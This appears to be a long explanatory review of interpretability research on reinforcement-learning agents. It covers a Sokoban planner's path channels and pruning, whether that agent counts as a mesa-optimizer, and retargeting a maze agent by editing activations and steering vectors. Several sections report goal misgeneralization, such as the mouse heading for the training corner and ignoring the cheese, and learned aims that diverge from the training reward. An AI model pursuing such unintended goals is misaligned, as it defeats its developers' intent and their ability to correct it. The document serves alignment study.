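Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 of the network's channels, many of which have a simple meaning. For instance, a square in a "box-right" channel is strongly active if the agent will later push a box right from that square. Twenty channels represent box movements in this way, 10 represent the agent's own movements, and 29 mix several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mainly mark objects such as targets, eight pass on the agent's next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

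Two boxes sometimes have to pass through the same square in different directions, which a single set of arrows can't represent. The network therefore has short-term channels for roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels for steps 10 to 50. Suppose one box will go right from a square and another will later go down from it. A long-term channel stores the later downward push, while the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. Once the agent has pushed the first box, this suppression ends and the downward push moves into the short-term "down" channel.

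To turn a box's route into actions, the network copies each push into the agent's channels, shifted by one square because the agent must stand behind the box. The agent's channels then build a path from the agent to the box. Four more channels pick out the next move at the agent's square, and another four spread it across the board, where the final block reads it.

### Growing a route from both ends

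The network builds routes with kernels, which here are 3 by 3 grids of weights. Each kernel computes a channel's activation at one square from the activations of the same or another channel at that square and its eight neighbours. The network applies the same kernels everywhere on the board, so a rule it learns works on every square.

The plan starts with the kernels that read the board. For a box-right channel, they activate squares to the right of a box, where a push to the right would take it, and squares to the left of a target, from which a push to the right would move a box onto it. This gives the network short pieces of route at the box and at the target.

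Plan extension kernels then lengthen the pieces one square at a time. If a box moves right from column 3, it lands in column 4, so the forward kernel activates "right" in column 4. If a route needs a push to the right from column 6, the box must first get there, so the backward kernel activates "right" in column 5. In simplified form, the new activation of the box-right channel *R* at row *r* and column *c* is

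*R*′(*r*, *c*) = *a* · *R*(*r*, *c* − 1) + *b* · *R*(*r*, *c* + 1) + *T* − *w* · *O* − *S*

The first two terms extend a route forward and backward. *T* is the contribution from routes that could turn at this square, *O* is the total strength of the other three directions there, and *S* is a stopping signal. This sketch leaves out the gates that control the network's memory. The real network also spreads the computation across several channels in different layers.

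The kernels for going straight have larger weights than the ones for turning, so a route usually continues straight until something blocks it. The extension kernels alone would extend the route past the target or into a wall. The stopping signal prevents this by subtracting activation at targets, boxes and walls.

Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a transition model because they encode where a box ends up after a push. The model is narrow because it extends each box's route separately and doesn't represent the whole board after every move.

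### A box with two equally good routes

In one test level, a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down, and neither route is better. Both routes are visible in the box channels by the second tick of the first step. At the box's own square, "down" and "right" have similar activations, and the extension kernels lengthen both routes over the next few ticks.

By the last tick of the second step, the network has settled on "down" at the box's square. The kernels that connect the short-term channels make each direction strengthen itself and weaken the others, so a small lead grows quickly. In a made-up example, "down" starts at 1.00 and "right" at 0.90, and each loses half of the other's value in every round. After one round they are at 0.55 and 0.40, and after two at 0.35 and about 0.13. In the third round, "right" falls below zero. In the real network, the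 leading direction also reinforces itself, so it stays strong while the other disappears.

This winner-takes-all mechanism can choose a route only if one has some advantage over the other. Here, the weights happen to make "down" strengthen itself slightly more than "right" does. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active and the network never chose one. Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so they can keep a later plan for a square that the agent needs for something else first.

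### Backing out of a dead end

A route can also look promising and then fail. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in a 20-by-20 level, where a route growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight because the kernels for going straight are stronger. The route then turned and ran into a wall.

Wall squares produce strongly negative activations, which the extension kernels spread just as they spread positive ones. Here, the kernels carried the negative values back along the route toward the junction. As the failed branch weakened, it stopped suppressing the other direction at the junction, and a new branch grew until it met the route coming from the box. Because a suppressed direction can recover when the competing one weakens, the Sokoban network doesn't need to keep a list of untried branches and return to the latest one, as an ordinary search program might.

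To test this explanation, the researchers changed the negative values near that wall to positive ones. The network then kept the failed route and planned straight through the wall. They also searched 512 levels for moments when part of a plan suddenly lost more than half its strength next to a negative square. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in the short-term channels often serve other purposes, such as suppressing rival directions, and they didn't filter those cases out. The evidence for pruning is therefore good for distant plans but much less complete for imminent ones.

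### How well the account holds up

If the path channels hold the plan, the agent should play much worse when they lose what they have built up over earlier steps. Taufeeque and colleagues ran the network on the previous board with an empty memory, and used the result to replace the activations in chosen channels. Those channels kept whatever the network could work out in a single step but lost everything older. The share of medium-difficulty levels that the agent solved fell as follows:

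| Channels that lost their stored information | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because they involve the same number of channels. The drop was about four times as large for the path channels, but the 10.5% drop for the other channels means that the network also keeps some useful information outside its plan.

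The researchers then edited the channels directly to make the agent take a different action, counting an edit as a success if it worked for any alternative direction. Edits to the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% achieved with the 2024 probes by the same lenient measure. Edits to the agent's channels succeeded in 53.2%, far more than the probes' 20.7%. The 53.2% probably understates the influence of the agent's channels, because they affect its moves only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moments when it was.

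A good account of a mechanism should also help somebody repair it. The agent solves the 20 by 20 level with the dead end but fails on versions of 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. The activations show why, since a route fades as it gets longer. The researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2, without any retraining, and the agent solved the 40 by 40 version. It also solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, where it had previously failed beyond 15 by 15. (The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and describes 1.4 as a failure, in which the plan gets stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere change chaotically.)

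The factor has to be chosen carefully. If a route keeps 80% of its strength with each new square, only about 3.5% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the share kept per square to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the signal grows with distance and even a bad route becomes hard to cancel. The real network limits how large its activations can get, but the same trade-off probably applies.

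The algorithm doesn't seem to be specific to one training run. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRCs from different random starting points and found path channels and extension kernels in all four, and a clear winner-takes-all pattern in most. In the original network, this pattern appeared after 19 million of the two billion training steps.

This account leaves much unexplained. Routes tend to grow toward boxes and targets rather than in every direction, at least when the box and target are within 10 to 15 squares of each other, and the researchers don't know what guides them. They can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The 21 unlabelled channels may be involved, since the network seems to use some of them on harder levels.

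### Where the targets are, and what makes them goals

No single channel in this account represents the goal of solving the level. The closest candidates are the eight channels that mark objects, mainly targets, but these mostly describe the current board. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict their activations from the current positions of objects alone with a correlation of 71%, and adding the agent's future moves raised it only to 77%. For the box channels, the same addition raised the correlation from 21% to 66%.

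The object channels affect behaviour. According to the researchers' informal notes, ablating one of them, which combines targets, boxes and the agent's future positions, changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels. The network also locates targets from the encoded board, which every layer receives directly. Kernels use it to start and stop routes at targets.

A marked square becomes a goal only because these kernels start routes that lead to it, such as a "right" route on the squares to its left and a "down" route on the squares above it. The rule that boxes belong on targets is therefore spread over the weights that begin, extend and stop routes in four directions. This is the second of the three cases from the beginning, in which the same aim is built into many goal-specific rules.

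Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the path activations serve as a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. The path activations do something similar for routes, because positive values spread from boxes and targets, negative values spread from obstacles, and the network selects the strongest direction. But the same activations are also the plan. The network has no separate component that scores a finished route, so an engineer couldn't replace the scoring without changing the routes.

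The final block produces an ordinary estimate of future reward. Training uses this estimate, but the agent doesn't use it to choose moves. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) could reproduce the estimate almost perfectly from activations averaged over the board, and concluded that their probes were probably counting the squares the agent still had to cross. They looked for separate values for different plans and found none.

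A goal might also exist as a series of smaller aims, such as "fill this target next". The 2024 paper tested this with a probe for the target the agent would fill next. The probe's F1 score was only 54.3%, and edits based on it changed the agent's actions as intended in 4.6% of cases on average and 13.2% at best. Edits based on a similar probe for the next box worked in 5.5% of cases on average and 15.1% at best. As with the edits to box routes, leftover information on other squares may have cancelled the change. The later work suggests a more basic explanation, that the agent may not store a choice of next target at all. Routes for several boxes grow at the same time, and which target gets filled next may simply follow from how those routes develop.

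Treating boxes separately can also stop the agent from solving a level. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target. Each route makes sense by itself, but a target holds only one box. A network that scored the whole arrangement against the goal of filling every target should reject this plan.

### A preference carried by timing

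The agent usually takes short routes, as the penalty for each step in training encouraged it to do. It chooses them because the network finishes building them first. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't represent a route's length.

If one route is 7 squares long and another is 13, and both grow by one square from each end in every round, the short one connects after four rounds and the long one would need seven. Once a route connects, its activations strengthen and the winner-takes-all mechanism deletes the other route, usually before it is complete.

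If this explanation is right, the network should choose a longer route over a shorter one when the longer route gets a head start. The researchers built a level with a left route of 13 squares and a right route of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting memory, each with two squares missing before the target. The network completed both and chose the longer left route. When they left three squares missing on the left and two on the right, it chose the right route.

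In the first result, both routes had the same distance left to grow, so timing alone doesn't explain the outcome. The left route won because it reached the target with a higher activation, which the researchers attribute to the strong kernels for going straight. Together, the two results show that the network doesn't choose a route by comparing total lengths. Both results come from a single level, so we can't tell from them how often strength rather than timing decides between routes.

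The agent's preference for short routes comes from the speed at which routes grow, so an engineer who wanted to remove it would have no stored preference to delete. Changing that speed would disturb everything else the extension kernels do. The preference is also a small example of a learned aim that differs from the training reward. The two agree in ordinary levels but diverge when someone writes half-finished routes into the agent's memory.

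### Does the agent search?

Researchers disagree about what to call this process, and some have changed their minds. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search. They had seen it revise a plan, but had not found two plans at once or any mechanism for choosing between them. They also compared the agent with A\*, a standard search algorithm that follows the most promising partial solution first. The number of extra steps the agent needed for a level was barely related to the number of positions A\* had to examine.

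Bush and colleagues reached a different view by decoding the agent's plans. They saw routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and described the process as resembling parallel bidirectional search. Their evidence was qualitative, but the kernels found later perform the operations their description requires.

The later findings also weaken the reasons for doubt. In the level with two equally good routes, the network represents both at once and has a mechanism for choosing between them. The comparison with A\* looks less important, because a network that extends many routes in parallel need not take longer on the levels where a program that examines positions one at a time would.

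The agent clearly does part of what the 2024 paper defines as search, because it generates several partial plans and selects among them. It is less clear whether it evaluates the plans' predicted outcomes. The activations for a route weaken when it hits a wall and strengthen when it connects to a target, so they carry information about whether the route will work. But they also reflect a built-in preference for "down" over "right" and for straight lines over turns, and they don't predict how the whole level will end. The agent seems to search for a route for each box, but there is much less evidence that it searches among complete solutions to the level, as a textbook bidirectional search would.

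The agent meets the looser conditions for planning that Bush and colleagues set. The original evidence was weakest on how the agent evaluates its plans, and the pruning mechanism now shows how it does this.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Researchers at FAR AI, the group behind both Taufeeque papers, called the agent a mesa-optimizer in their 2024 post *Pacing Outside the Box*, before anybody had found a search mechanism in it. A commenter objected that the definition requires internal search, and that the agent might just use its extra time to analyse the current board more thoroughly. Replying to a more enthusiastic comment, one of the researchers called the agent a really good candidate and said it remained to be seen how good.

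By 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues were much more confident. They wrote that they had found a mesa-optimizer and could point to both its planning process and its learned value function. They noted that this value function ignores the penalty for each step, and called this difference from the training reward benign. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues were more cautious about the value function. They described the agent as a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but with only "sort of a value function".

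That hesitation matters because Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires both internal search and an explicitly represented objective. The Sokoban agent arguably does search internally, at least for individual boxes, but it's doubtful that it explicitly represents its objective. Its network represents where the targets are, but the instruction to fill them exists only in the way the kernels treat targets, and the preference for short routes isn't represented anywhere. The slides define a mesa-optimizer more loosely, as any AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer, and the agent fits that definition quite well.

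The explicit objective is the more useful half for anyone hoping to correct an AI's goals. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that if agents based on language models search internally, researchers will be able to find, audit and correct those agents' goals. Their Sokoban work supports the hope of finding and auditing goals, because it shows in some detail how a learned planner works. It gives less support for correcting them, because the edits changed the agent's routes and actions but didn't give it a different goal.

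### Moving a target and giving the agent a new goal

In one sense, the agent accepts a new goal in every level, because the targets are in different places each time and the same kernels build routes to them. If somebody could write a false target into the network and erase a real one, the agent might well push a box to the false one.

Such an edit would probably need to change many parts of the network at once. Changing only the object channels would leave the encoded board unchanged, and kernels in every layer would still start routes at the real target. Editing the board image before it enters the network would be much easier, but would only change what the agent sees.

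Even a successful edit would change only where the boxes go. An engineer could perhaps make the agent gather its boxes in one part of the board by placing false targets there. But no set of target markers can specify a goal such as visiting every square without touching a box, or keeping the boxes as far apart as possible. The kernels start routes at boxes and targets and join them up, and the network has no input for specifying a different task.

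An earlier network from the same line of research has this limitation in a simpler form. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* describes a small network that connects two points in a maze. It marks dead ends as negative and works back from them. At a junction, it continues with a negative mark if every branch it has followed there is a dead end, and with a positive mark if one leads to either point. The method works for any two points, so the post calls the network technically a learned optimizer. But the network can only connect points, and the post concludes that it isn't very useful for studying more capable systems.

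In *Searching for Goals*, a later investigation of a different agent, Bush similarly notes in passing that the Sokoban environment makes retargeting infeasible. He doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that every level has the same aim. Training varied the positions of the targets, so the network learned to take those as an input. But the rule for what to do with a target was always the same, so nothing encouraged the network to keep it in a form that somebody could replace.

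## Can a maze-solving network be sent elsewhere by editing its activations?

Crossing a maze is simpler than Sokoban, because the agent only has to reach one square. In 2023, researchers edited a maze-solving network's activations while it was running to insert a false destination, and the agent often went there. This may not have changed its goal, since the agent could still have been looking for the same thing but been misled about where it was.

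### Cheese near a corner

Langosco and colleagues adapted a maze game in which a mouse starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is normally on a random square, but they followed an idea of Hubinger's and always put it in the top right corner during training. When they moved it afterwards, the agent ignored it and went to the top right corner.

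The researchers also trained networks with the cheese on a random square within a larger region around that corner, up to 15 by 15 squares. When the region has more than one square, an agent that simply goes to the corner will often miss the cheese, so training rewarded these agents for reacting to the cheese itself. Agents trained with larger regions more often found cheese that could be anywhere in the maze. But the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which surprised the researchers.

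*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies the network whose training region was 5 by 5. This network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it chooses each move from a picture of the whole maze, with no memory of earlier moves. The mazes measure up to 25 by 25 squares and contain no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse goes to it in some mazes, heads for the top right in others, and occasionally ends up in neither place.

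### Predicting which way the mouse goes

In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the corner run together at first and then split. Mini and colleagues call the place where they split the decision square. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 runs where the maze had a decision square and the cheese was outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese often enough that somebody who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression was right 82.4% of the time using only three distances:

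- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse is less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increases. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Leaving it out lowers accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) give an example in an earlier online post with the same title as the paper. In one maze, the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't detour two squares for cheese farther from the corner.

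The effect of straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese is odd, because the mouse can't walk through walls. Only the number of steps would matter to an agent that maximised its discounted reward. Mini and colleagues conclude that cheese attracts the mouse more when it is visually close. The straight-line effect is the least secure of the three. When they repeated the analysis on the networks with training regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, it vanished in three of the 13 networks and reversed in one, while the other two effects kept their direction in all 13. Each of these analyses used only about 550 mazes, so some of the variation may be noise.

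Guesses that use the three distances are wrong 17.6% of the time, compared with 28.6% without them, so a good deal of the behaviour remains unexplained. Still, the improvement shows that the network learned more than just to go to the corner. Mini and colleagues describe it as pursuing several goals whose influence depends on the situation, as shard theory would predict.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

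A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, for 32,768 activations in total. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive values moved with it. They inspected the channels visually and found 11 that track the cheese.

They tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze, a form of activation patching. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should change the network's decision only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the decision mostly through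 the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

Another test gave weaker support. Mini and colleagues measured the average change in the probabilities of all moves, over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

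By this measure, replacing the cheese-tracking channels had about 70% as much effect when the cheese had not moved as when it had. But the measure averages over every square, so it can hide a large change at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice. The result at those decision squares is probably more informative.

### One activation out of 32,768

If channel 55 passes the position of the cheese to the rest of the network, a false position should attract the mouse. To test this, Mini and colleagues set one activation in the channel to +5.5 at every move and let the rest of the network run as usual. The channel's grid covers the whole 25 by 25 maze, so each activation corresponds to an area about one and a half squares wide. The mouse often walked to the area they had chosen and ignored the real cheese.

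They had chosen the value 5.5 by hand, using a single maze. The same kind of edit to channel 88 had a very similar effect, but editing channel 42 influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. In another version, they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0.

To measure success, they used the *normalized path probability*. Take the direct path from the start to the target, and let *p*₁ to *p*ₜ be the probabilities that the network gives to the *t* correct moves along it. The score is their geometric mean:

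*P* = (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

Suppose the correct moves on a four-step path have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The chance that the mouse walks straight to the target is their product, about 0.29, and the score is the fourth root of that, about 0.73. Taking the root makes paths of different lengths comparable. If every correct move has a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9 whether the path has four steps or 40.

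In 13 by 13 mazes without any real cheese, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These scores are not success rates, because long corridors can produce a high score even when the mouse nearly always takes a wrong turn. For example, if the mouse makes 19 of the correct moves on a 20-step path with 99% probability each, but takes the correct turn at one junction only 1% of the time, it scores about 0.79 even though it walks straight to the target in less than 1% of attempts.

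The unedited network is an important baseline, since the mouse would pass through many of the target squares without any edit. Mini and colleagues show its scores as a heatmap of the maze but don't give their average, so it's hard to judge how much of the edited network's 0.647 comes from the edit. They do report the ratio of edited to unedited scores for squares at different distances from the path between the start and the top right corner. The average ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edit made the mouse more likely to go to distant squares as well as close ones.

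Moving the real cheese to the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese, which they did not find. That is plausible, but some of the gap may instead come from the crudeness of the edits. Moving the cheese changes the network's input image, so it can affect every channel in every layer, with values like those that occurred in training. The edits put an artificial value in at most 11 places in a single layer.

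### Why distant squares resist

The edits work better for squares near the path to the top right corner than for squares far from it. The mouse is also less likely to go for real cheese that is far from the corner, so when edits for distant squares fail, it is probably for the same reason. Mini and colleagues also replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from mazes where the cheese was in the bottom right corner. The mouse usually went to the top right instead.

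Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the cheese from a maze and found that one of Langosco and colleagues' networks still steered the mouse toward the corner. At a junction where the mouse could go up or left, and left led to the corner, the network chose left with 96% probability, so it wasn't simply preferring to go up.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a re-analysis of the network that Mini and colleagues studied, shows how the attractions to the cheese and to the corner come together near the end of the computation. Several channels in the last convolutional layer seem to represent directions. Channel 73, for example, is strongly active when the mouse should go right. When the cheese was in the training region and this channel was highly active at a decision square, the cheese was to the right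 in nearly every maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right almost every time the channel was highly active, but the cheese was in that direction in only about a third of the mazes. In the others, the path to the right led to the corner.

Channel 121 does the same for "up", and the re-analysis includes a causal test. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, setting the channel to zero raised the rate at which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The mouse rarely needs to go up in these mazes, so the edit would not work as a general fix. But the result shows that editing the cheese-tracking channels changes only part of what decides the move. Some of the direction channels that those edits have to influence will still point to the top right corner.

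Maze size has a less clear effect. Mini and colleagues found that the average score after an edit falls as mazes get larger, which makes sense because large mazes contain more distant squares. However, Turner had reported in a follow-up post the impression that the mouse was less retargetable in small mazes. Both could be true, because the unedited mouse already has a fair chance of reaching most squares in a small maze, so the score can be high even when the edit adds little.

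### Two steering vectors

Editing single activations requires knowing which channels to edit. Before they had found the channels, the researchers had discovered a simpler method that uses the whole layer. Let *A* be all 32,768 activations in the layer when the mouse is on its starting square. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes:

*c* = *A*(maze with cheese) − *A*(same maze without cheese)

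They use *c* as a steering vector at every move, with a strength α of −1 to subtract it or +1 to add it. On the starting square, subtracting it exactly reproduces the activations of a maze without cheese, so the mouse ignores the cheese there, as expected. Once the mouse moves, its new position changes the activations, and the subtraction may not still work.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn toward the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size to the activations made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, so the vector wasn't working merely by disturbing the network. Turner found that the method also worked on the other networks whose mouse ever seeks the cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the network with the 2 by 2 training region. But adding the vector (α = +1) did not make the mouse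 more likely to seek the cheese.

The top-right vector began with an observation by Grietzer. The mouse is more strongly attracted to the top right when an open path leads all the way into the extreme corner of the picture. The researchers therefore opened such a path in a maze and took the difference:

*t* = *A*(maze with a path to the extreme corner) − *A*(original maze)

(The main text of the paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, but its appendix and Turner's post both describe this order.) In some mazes, the unedited mouse stopped at a dead end short of the top right corner, but adding *t* sent it to the corner. The mouse still behaved reasonably when Turner increased the strength several times over, but at 20 times the normal strength it tended to go down and left from every square. When the researchers subtracted *c* and added *t* at the same time, the mouse ignored the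 cheese and went to the corner.

Adding the top-right vector works, but subtracting it has almost no effect, which is the reverse of the pattern for the cheese vector. Turner wrote that he did not know why.

Grietzer had suggested that the cheese vector may control whether the network registers cheese at a particular place. Subtracting the vector would then stop the network from registering the cheese, but adding it would change nothing if the network already registers the cheese clearly. The same reasoning could explain the top-right vector. The original maze has no path to the extreme corner, so adding the vector would make the network react as if there were one, while subtracting it would have no effect because there is no signal of a path to remove.

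If this explanation is right, adding the cheese vector should attract the mouse in a maze without cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector should weaken the attraction of the corner in a maze with the extra path. Both predictions would be easy to check. One existing result doesn't fit the explanation well. For the network with a 6 by 6 training region, Turner found a maze where adding the cheese vector increased cheese-seeking even though cheese was already present.

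### A new goal or a false sighting

Editing the maze network's activations could give it a new goal, like changing the setting on a thermostat, or could change only where it registers the cheese, like interfering with the thermostat's sensor. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a room at 20 degrees. Somebody can make the heating come on by changing the setting to 30 or by making the sensor always read 10. With the new setting, the heating goes off again when the room reaches 30 degrees, but with the false reading it never goes off, because the setting is still 20 and the reading stays at 10.

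The appendix on the cheese vector supports the sensor interpretation. In several mazes, subtracting the vector led to the same moves as removing the cheese from the picture. A vector from one maze also worked in another maze with different walls, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector reduced the mouse's attraction to cheese in general, the position of the cheese shouldn't matter. Subtracting the vector and removing the cheese did have different effects in a few mazes, so Mini and colleagues call this interpretation an important approximation, not a complete explanation.

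Another of Turner's results also suggests that the top-right vector marks a place in the network's input picture, not a general preference for corners. When he took the vector from a small maze and added it to the network's activations in a large one, the mouse went to the middle of the large maze. The network receives pictures of a fixed size, with padding around smaller mazes, so the top right of a small maze is closer to the middle of the picture.

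A reader of the original post raised a similar objection, asking why the researchers saw channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. The reply was that any motivation must consist of simpler computations that don't look like motivation individually. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network that draws the mouse toward a marked place, normally the cheese's location, so moving the mark would count as changing the motivation.

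That reply is reasonable for this agent. The network needs the position of the cheese only to choose where to go. Channel 55 also largely fits the definition of a goal representation, since it encodes what the mouse is steering toward when it seeks the cheese, and the mouse's behaviour partly depends on this channel.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goal representations are redundant, distributed and retargetable, and they have evidence for each. Several channels carry the position of the cheese, moving the real cheese works better than editing all 11 of them, and changing a single activation can redirect the mouse. The difference between channels 55 and 42 supports their view that these channels belong to more than one goal-seeking circuit. If the channels only passed a position to one central decision process, editing any of them should have much the same effect.

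But the edit can only specify a place, which someone has to choose for each maze. It can't make the mouse look for a different kind of thing. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. An edit that made this agent seek red lines wherever they appeared would change its goal in a way that moving the mark in channel 55 does not.

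Nobody has located the part of the cheese-seeking network that makes it head for a marked square. That part may be spread over the weights of the later layers, as the Sokoban network's rule for targets is. The attraction to the top-right corner is even harder to replace, because adding the top-right vector can strengthen it but subtracting the vector doesn't remove it. The network therefore seems to have a replaceable position for the cheese and a fairly fixed habit of going to the top right, so it can be retargeted only to some destinations and with the old habit still active.

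### Later experiments with mazes

Some later studies used the maze game for other purposes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a new version of the corner maze for studying how to prevent the wrong goal from forming in training, rather than how to edit it afterwards. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024), Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg trained a maze network with a different design and used probes to detect cheese at one chosen position. The probes scored over 99% in most of the convolutional layers.

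That score is weak evidence about goals, because a probe on the first layer already reached 99.88% and the cheese is visible in the input. Oozeer and colleagues also used only mazes without cheese as the comparison for mazes with cheese at that position, so a probe could succeed by detecting cheese anywhere in the maze, without reading its position.

A more informative extension uses Heist, a maze game in which the agent has to pick up a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a smaller network trained on this game. The same channels in this network respond to all four objects, with a different level of activation for each, so no object has its own channels like the ones that tracked the cheese.

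To test whether these levels control the agent's choice, the author built a maze with four arms, one object in each and no locks. Without edits, the agent went for the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but in only 52% of trials. Steering vectors like those Mini and colleagues used worked much less well. Editing a channel at a single location could also redirect the agent, but most of the successful edits needed values well beyond the network's normal range.

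Adding the same number everywhere can't mark a place on the map, so this edit seems closer to changing which object the agent seeks. But it may still work by misrepresenting how far the game has progressed. Many activations are strongly negative at the start of a game and rise toward zero as the agent collects the keys. Adding a positive number makes them resemble activations from a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is the next target. The agent could then be seeking the keys in its usual order but starting too far along. This doesn't explain why adding a negative number makes it seek the red key, and the author is uncertain about that too.

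Editing activations can also make the agent avoid parts of the map. In the same kind of maze, setting the activations in three of the four arms to zero sent the agent into the remaining arm every time. Zero is within the normal range for these activations, so this result is better evidence about the network's ordinary mechanism than the large offsets are. The agent avoided the edited arms whichever objects they contained, so the edit changed which places looked worth visiting. Like the edit to channel 55, it controls where the agent goes and not what it looks for.

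## What happens when the goal is not a place on a map?

The edits to the maze network could send the mouse to a chosen square, but many goals aren't tied to a square. An agent that has to gather coal must find some in every new world, and it may need to make a tool first. Thomas Bush, who led the probing study of the Sokoban agent, looked for changeable goals of this kind in *Searching for Goals*. Wentworth's idea of retargeting an AI's search inspired the experiment. Bush also posted the experiment online in 2025 as *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, where he called it preliminary.

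### A world with many tasks

Bush's agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The player explores, fights monsters, gathers materials and crafts tools, and earns a reward for each new achievement. Many achievements depend on earlier ones. To make a torch, for instance, the agent has to bring wood and coal to a crafting table. It needs a stone pickaxe to mine the coal, and a wooden pickaxe to mine the stone for that tool.

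Bush trained the agent, a model-free transformer with about 5 million parameters, for a billion steps. It reads a record of its recent observations. Bush chose Craftax because the game has no single end goal and the same skills, such as navigation and combat, help with many tasks. He thought this might encourage the agent to develop long-range reasoning that it could use for different goals.

### Looking for the current goal

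If the agent keeps track of its current goal, a probe might be able to detect that goal in its activations. Bush trained linear probes to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next kind of item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. These probes were highly accurate, but so were probes that were given only the raw observation.

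This baseline matters because the situation often makes the next step obvious. If the agent has a stone pickaxe and is standing beside coal, anyone looking at the screen could guess that it will mine the coal. A probe on the activations would predict the same thing even if the network had only passed its input along. The probes' accuracy is therefore no evidence of a stored goal. In Sokoban, by contrast, probes on the activations predicted the boxes' routes far better than probes on the board did.

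Bush concluded that the activations contain no information about goals beyond what is in the observation, but the result does not support so strong a claim. If the observation nearly settles what the agent will do next, probes of the activations would do no better than probes of the observation, even if the agent did store a goal. A better test would use only the moments when the observation leaves the choice open, such as when coal and iron are equally close. A linear probe can also miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly. The agent might also have a longer-term aim, such as preparing for a fight, that none of the four labels captures.

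Bush also used the probes' vectors as steering vectors, but this did not make the agent pursue other goals. This too is weak evidence against a stored goal, because an edit can fail in one form or layer and work in another. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports this in networks that control robots. In π0.5, editing layers 2 or 5 could select a task, but editing layers 9 or 13 could not. In SmolVLA, adding a single vector at every word of the instruction failed in all 150 attempts, while using a separate vector for each position in the instruction worked in 26 of 50.

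### Copying weights from a retrained agent

Bush then looked for goals in the weights. Earlier work on language models had shown that copying a small share of a retrained model's weights into the original can carry over much of what it learned. Bush adapted this to goals in three steps. For cow hunting, they work like this:

1. **Retrain.** He trains the agent for another 50 million steps in which it earns rewards only for killing cows. A strong penalty on changes to the weights keeps the retrained agent close to the original.
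2. **Transplant.** He ranks the weights by how much they changed and copies only the most-changed ones into the original agent, leaving its other weights alone.
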